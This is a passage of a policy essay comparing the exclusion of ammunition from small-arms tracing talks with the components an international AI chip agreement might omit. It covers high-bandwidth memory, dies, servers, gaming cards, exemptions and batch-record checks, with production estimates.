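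A treaty among a few states could set stricter obligations, but its value would depend on which states joined. The United States and its allies could agree on numbering and resale reports and impose them on buyers through export licences, much as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. The group would not need China's agreement, but China would have no duties and a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Even allies need persuading. The MATCH Act, one of the two bills included with the Chip Security Act in the defence package, would give partners 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

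A treaty between the United States and China would be harder to reach than a universal agreement but more valuable, because it could include inspections and exchanges of location data, which a universal text would almost certainly lack. Both governments would have to fear each other's AI enough to open some of their own sites. Baker's hypothetical treaty and MIRI's draft both assume this kind of willingness. The tracing talks don't show that it exists, but they are poor evidence against it, since no government there feared that a rival's unregistered small arms would threaten its survival.

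The third form is a political text that states later turn into a treaty. This has not happened to the Instrument, and any state that opposes a treaty can still block the conversion. Negotiators of a chip agreement could reduce this problem by including a date on which willing states would open a binding protocol without needing everyone's consent.

Commitments on chips may instead become binding through contracts and national law. Nvidia's location software went from optional to compulsory for one group of customers in about a year, and the Chip Security Act could legally require some form of checking. A universal political text could help by giving governments a common format for numbers and records, which each could write into its own law. A smaller treaty could add inspections later. States already combine a political text with a treaty for small arms, where the parties to the Firearms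 Protocol are also committed to the Instrument. For chips, this combination looks more achievable than one treaty containing every duty, although China would remain outside the most intrusive rules unless the United States accepted them too.

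## Which components would an AI chip agreement leave out?

An AI chip agreement would probably leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary server processors, because millions of people use them for purposes unrelated to AI. Leaving out high-bandwidth memory that is not yet attached to a chip would do more damage. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, so governments could control it fairly easily, but negotiators might overlook it if their mandate mentioned only AI chips. These predictions are inferences from the ammunition dispute and from how the industry builds chips.

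### Reasons and bargaining tools

Six things counted against including ammunition in 2005. The mandate did not mention it, factories made it in enormous quantities, and numbering each cartridge was difficult. Cartridges were also interchangeable, hunters and sports shooters bought them lawfully, and a major producer objected. Some of these were real difficulties, while others mainly helped opponents win the argument. One test is whether the problem would have remained if every government had wanted to include ammunition.

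In that case, it would not have mattered that the mandate did not mention ammunition. Governments had written the mandate and could have changed it, as they showed in 2021 by writing a new one that named ammunition.

The quantity of ammunition would have been a problem anyway. TheGunMag, an American gun owners' magazine, quoted Countryman as saying that the United States alone made over seven billion rounds a year. Even Oxfam Australia's *Ammunition in the Arms Trade Treaty*, from a charity that supported the treaty, accepted that such numbers made marking and record-keeping difficult. Quantity is an argument against tracking cartridges, but opponents also used it against licensing shipments, where it was largely a bargaining tool. The United States already licensed its imports and exports of ammunition, as Arms Control Today pointed out when Countryman called monitoring under the treaty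 "hugely impractical". Saferworld's *Ammunition and the ATT*, which dates from the treaty talks, found that most states already used the same licensing criteria for arms and ammunition.

Interchangeability was a real difficulty because a trafficker can easily replace a lost batch of cartridges. Marking cartridges was also difficult, though Brazil's laser engraving had made it easier. Lawful use made it hard to define which ammunition to cover. According to *Small but Lethal*, a study from the same period, most hunting and sporting rounds began as military designs, so the civilian and military versions are similar. Negotiators could not exempt hunters' ammunition without also exempting much of what armies use. The study also criticized reluctant states for not making their reasons clear, which suggests that some had no objection they wanted to defend in public.

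Because decisions required consensus, the United States, a major producer, could use the other difficulties to get cartridges excluded, even though its objection added no argument of its own. But Countryman's demand for a practical and effective proposal can also be used to test chip components, and some of them pass much more easily than cartridges do.

### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI chip is a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Other companies build the packages into servers, and networking equipment links the servers.

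| Item | Who makes it | Lawful users outside AI | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | Very few | Covered inside chips, easily missed when loose |
| Unpackaged dies | Mostly TSMC | None for AI dies, but many for other dies from the same factories | Batch records, or missed |
| Complete servers | Many assemblers | Few, for servers with AI chips | Covered through their chips |
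| Networking equipment | Many companies | Every data centre | Listed by site at most |
| Consumer graphics cards | Few chip designers, many card makers | Gamers, designers, researchers | Left out below a size limit |
| Ordinary server processors | Few designers | Almost every large organisation | Left out |

Few of the reasons for leaving out ammunition apply to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory almost exclusively for AI. It also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the 2025 supply by value. A rule on this memory would therefore burden few people outside the AI industry. The memory could also be marked, because the industry's technical standard provides for an electronic serial number in each stack.

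Once a packaging plant has fixed the memory next to the logic dies, the chip's number identifies both. One entry for an Nvidia B300 can record its 288 gigabytes of memory, so the memory stacks don't need separate entries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would also bar owners from salvaging parts from discarded chips without permission.

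A registry that began with finished chips would not record shipments of memory stacks that had yet to be packaged into chips. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls closed that market. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 875,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 150,000 910Cs in each quarter of 2025, so one month's shipments could supply almost six quarters of sales. The customers may have used some of the memory for other products.

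Logic dies raise a similar problem, but they are harder to separate from ordinary trade. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced dies, and most of its output goes into products such as phones and personal computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the advanced dies made in 2025. If a rule required a record for every advanced die, most of the records would concern phones and computers. A rule limited to AI dies would take much less work to follow, because the manufacturer knows which design it is making and can keep one record for each wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts dozens of dies.

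Dies normally spend only one to four weeks in testing and cutting before packaging begins, according to Epoch AI. If a company held several months' supply, inspectors would have reason to ask why. Without such checks, a government could stockpile dies and loose memory while it belonged to the agreement, then leave and package them quickly.

Complete servers should be easy to include, since their chips already have numbers. But if the agreement is carelessly worded, an importer could argue that a text on "chips" does not cover a crate of servers. MIRI's draft avoids this by covering any large enough set of AI chips, and it gives a rack with 72 Nvidia chips as an example. Many chips also pass through another company before they reach a user. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers assembled by Nvidia itself brought in only about 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as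 Dell and Supermicro build many of the others, and they would have to record which chips they put in each server. One entry for a rack could then stand for 72 chips, and about 1,390 entries would cover 100,000 chips.

Networking equipment has far more lawful users, but it matters for AI because training a large model requires much faster links between chips than running one does. MIRI's draft counts networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as "AI hardware", but it would only require governments to list the connections between the chips at each declared site, not to number each cable. The agreement's technical body could also limit the speed of those connections, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones. Governments are unlikely to go further, because numbering every switch and cable would affect every data centre, including the many that do no AI work.

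Consumer graphics cards are the closest parallel to hunting ammunition. Shops sell them to gamers, but they use much the same technology as AI chips. Researchers rely on consumer hardware too. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 998 citations of Apple's hardware in open AI research in 2026, against 472 for AMD's. It attributed this more to people running models on their own computers than to large-scale training.

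Governments can still set a threshold by performance, as the United States did in October 2023 when it brought Nvidia's fastest gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, under its export controls for China. MIRI's draft sets its threshold by quantity. An owner would have to declare a linked set of chips only if it exceeded 16 Nvidia H100s in computing power or memory, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. An RTX 4090 is rated at about a third of an H100's calculations per second, so an owner could link some 47 of them without having to declare them. The rule would therefore exempt ordinary gamers but cover a warehouse full of linked gaming cards.

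A chip agreement would lose very little by leaving out ordinary server processors, which run websites and payroll systems and are slow at the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's most common Blackwell systems contain one such processor for every two AI chips, so an inspector who had counted the AI chips would learn little more by counting the processors. MIRI's draft lets its members trade these processors freely with one another and restricts only sales to outsiders.

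### How memory differs from ammunition

Loose memory shares some features with ammunition. An AI chip performs poorly without it, separate factories make it, and one stack can often replace another of the same generation. But a chip does not use up its memory, which in this respect is more like a rifle barrel than a cartridge. Carle wanted to restrict ammunition because an army that receives no more cartridges will soon be unable to fire its rifles. A data centre that receives no more memory can go on using its existing chips for years. Controls on memory therefore limit how many new chips a country can make but do not affect the ones it already owns.

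AI chips use up electricity, which fits the description of ammunition better than any component does. It is interchangeable, nobody can mark it, and everybody has a lawful use for it. MIRI's draft does not try to trace electricity, but would use unusual power consumption as a clue to undeclared data centres.

### A year's chips and a year's cartridges

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei add up to about 8.4 million AI chips in the year to September 2025, and Amazon's chips would add roughly another million. The Amazon figure is particularly uncertain, since Epoch AI has cut its estimate for the company's Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Rounding the total up to ten million avoids understating the work of recording the chips.

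The B300 has eight memory stacks, about as many as any chip sold that year, and many chips have fewer. Ten million chips therefore need at most about 80 million stacks. As a rough check, Epoch AI puts the memory market at $31.4 billion over the same four quarters, and memory generally cost $10 to $20 per gigabyte. If each stack held 24 or 36 gigabytes, common sizes in 2025, that money would have bought between 44 and 131 million stacks.

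American factories alone make over seven billion cartridges a year, or about 700 for each AI chip and nearly 90 for each memory stack. Recording every stack individually would therefore take only about 1 per cent as many entries as recording every American cartridge individually. The table also shows the effect of recording by batch, using invented batch sizes.

| Item | Number made in a year | Records if kept by batch |
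|---|---|---|
| Cartridges, United States only | Over 7 billion | 70,000, for batches of 100,000 |
| Memory stacks, worldwide | Up to 80 million | 80,000, for batches of 1,000 |
| AI chips, worldwide | About 10 million | Each chip keeps its own record |

Memory would be easier to control than ammunition mainly because each batch has fewer buyers. The number of items matters less, since batch records make large numbers of either manageable. A batch of cartridges may end up with dozens of dealers and thousands of shooters, and somebody has to make a new entry each time it is divided. A batch of memory normally goes from one of three makers to a packaging plant, where its stacks become part of numbered chips.

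### Exempting whole classes of chip

Negotiators could also name every component and still exempt many of the chips, such as those in gaming cards. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, so its data cannot be used to measure how much computing power this exemption would release, but a rough estimate is possible. On paper, a million RTX 4090s equal about 330,000 H100s. Based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the main makers shipped AI chips equal to about 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. Matching that would take about 13.5 million RTX 4090s. Even this comparison overstates the cards' usefulness, because they have less memory than AI chips and slower links to one another. The exemption seems tolerable if the agreement limits how many cards one owner may link.

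An exemption for chips already in use would leave out far more. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold AI chips equal to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that 16 million of these were in operation. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued through 2026, an exemption agreed at the end of the year would cover the equivalent of about 66 million H100s. Each month of talks would add to the exempt stock, and governments that expected an agreement would have a reason to buy early.

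Supporters of the exemption could reply that new chips would soon outnumber old ones. At the same rate of growth, the 20 million would make up 30 per cent of the total after one year and 9 per cent after two. The exempt chips would also wear out, since AI chips typically last three to six years. MIRI's draft rejects this argument because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. On its figures, a developer with 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's upper limit on training. A government that linked 1 per cent of the 20 million chips and used them as efficiently could do the same training in about an hour and a half.

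Registering existing chips would also be much easier than re-marking old army rifles, because AI chips already have factory serial numbers and sellers have recent sales records. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so these five companies' inventories would cover most of it. The rest would take longer to find. MIRI expects that investigators could probably find a site with 10,000 chips easily, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

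The political difficulty may be greater than the practical one. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* (2026) quotes an estimate that Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025. This is about 6 per cent of the 20 million, though the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms use abroad. The five American companies had more than ten times as much. An exemption for existing chips would therefore favour the United States, and China would have good reason to refuse it.

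Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably want their own exemption, as some delegations did for government weapons in the tracing talks. Governments do not publish how many AI chips these bodies have, so outsiders cannot say how much computing power such an exemption would leave out of the agreement. As a compromise, MIRI's draft suggests more automated checks at sensitive sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. It concedes that some agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other governments may consider separate rules unfair.

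A full exemption for military chips would also be easy to abuse. The Instrument has a rule for army weapons that pass into civilian hands, but with chips the greater danger is that civilian stock passes to the military. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 civilian chips and then transfers 30,000 of them to its defence ministry. If these disappear from the register, other governments can't tell whether the country has 70,000 chips or 100,000. They would at least know how many the ministry had received if the register recorded the transfer. Governments could therefore excuse military chips from location reports and ordinary inspections but still include them in the national total.

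### Closing the gaps

The simplest remedy is to name the components in the mandate. This would prevent a repeat of the argument over whether "small arms and light weapons" included ammunition. But negotiating the list would take time, and a government that objected to one item might block the whole mandate. The list could be short, with loose memory and AI dies as the priority, since finished chips and servers would be covered anyway.

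Negotiators should describe these items by what they do, because product names change every year or two. MIRI's draft goes further and lets the head of its technical body change the size limit for undeclared chip clusters immediately, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. A small group of governments might accept this, but states that rejected even voluntary annexes in 2005 would probably not let officials rewrite their obligations.

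Batch records would allow a simple check of the totals for loose memory. In a hypothetical case, the makers ship one million stacks to a packaging plant. The plant reports 120,000 chips with eight stacks each, which accounts for 960,000. It also reports 25,000 stacks ruined in packaging and 15,000 still in its warehouse, so the figures add up. If the warehouse held only 5,000, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 10,000.

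The weak point of this check is that a plant could exaggerate how many stacks it ruined. If plants worldwide overstated their losses by 800,000 stacks, or 1 per cent of 80 million, they could divert enough for 100,000 chips. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining the scrap. Individual serial numbers would help them more, but at the invented cost of $10 per item used earlier for chips, recording 80 million stacks would cost $800 million a year. That is about 2.5 per cent of what buyers spent on memory, and reading the electronic numbers automatically should reduce the cost.

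Reports from the three memory makers would be even simpler to arrange. Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean and Micron is American, so two governments could require the reports without a wider agreement. The companies would object to revealing who their customers are and how much they sell to them, and the South Korean government would take those objections seriously because Samsung and SK Hynix are among the most valuable companies in Asia. But all three makers have sold out their supply, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, so buyers are unlikely to go elsewhere to avoid the paperwork. The reports would become less useful if China made much more of its own memory, and MIRI already notes an emerging Chinese supply chain for AI chips in its draft.

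American export policy already depends on information of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a January 2026 rule that limits exports of Nvidia's H200 to China to half of the chip's total American sales. Exporters must also show that the exports won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. Officials can't judge such a claim without knowing roughly how much memory and packaging each chip requires.

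Governments might nevertheless leave loose memory to a separate process, as they did with ammunition. The ammunition process took 18 years to produce a global framework, which contains no duty to mark or trace. At the recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing power would increase about elevenfold in two years, so a postponement would need a fixed end date.

In the meantime, governments could require export licences for loose memory without tracing each stack, much as the Arms Trade Treaty does for ammunition. Bromund (2013), in *Is Ammunition a Flash Point in the Arms Trade Treaty Negotiations?*, wrote that the draft treaty had lighter rules for ammunition because it is consumable and exporters ship it in tens of millions of rounds. Memory makers also ship tens of millions of stacks a year, but the stacks last as long as the chips they go into, and the buyers are mostly a few large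 companies that could report what they did with the memory.
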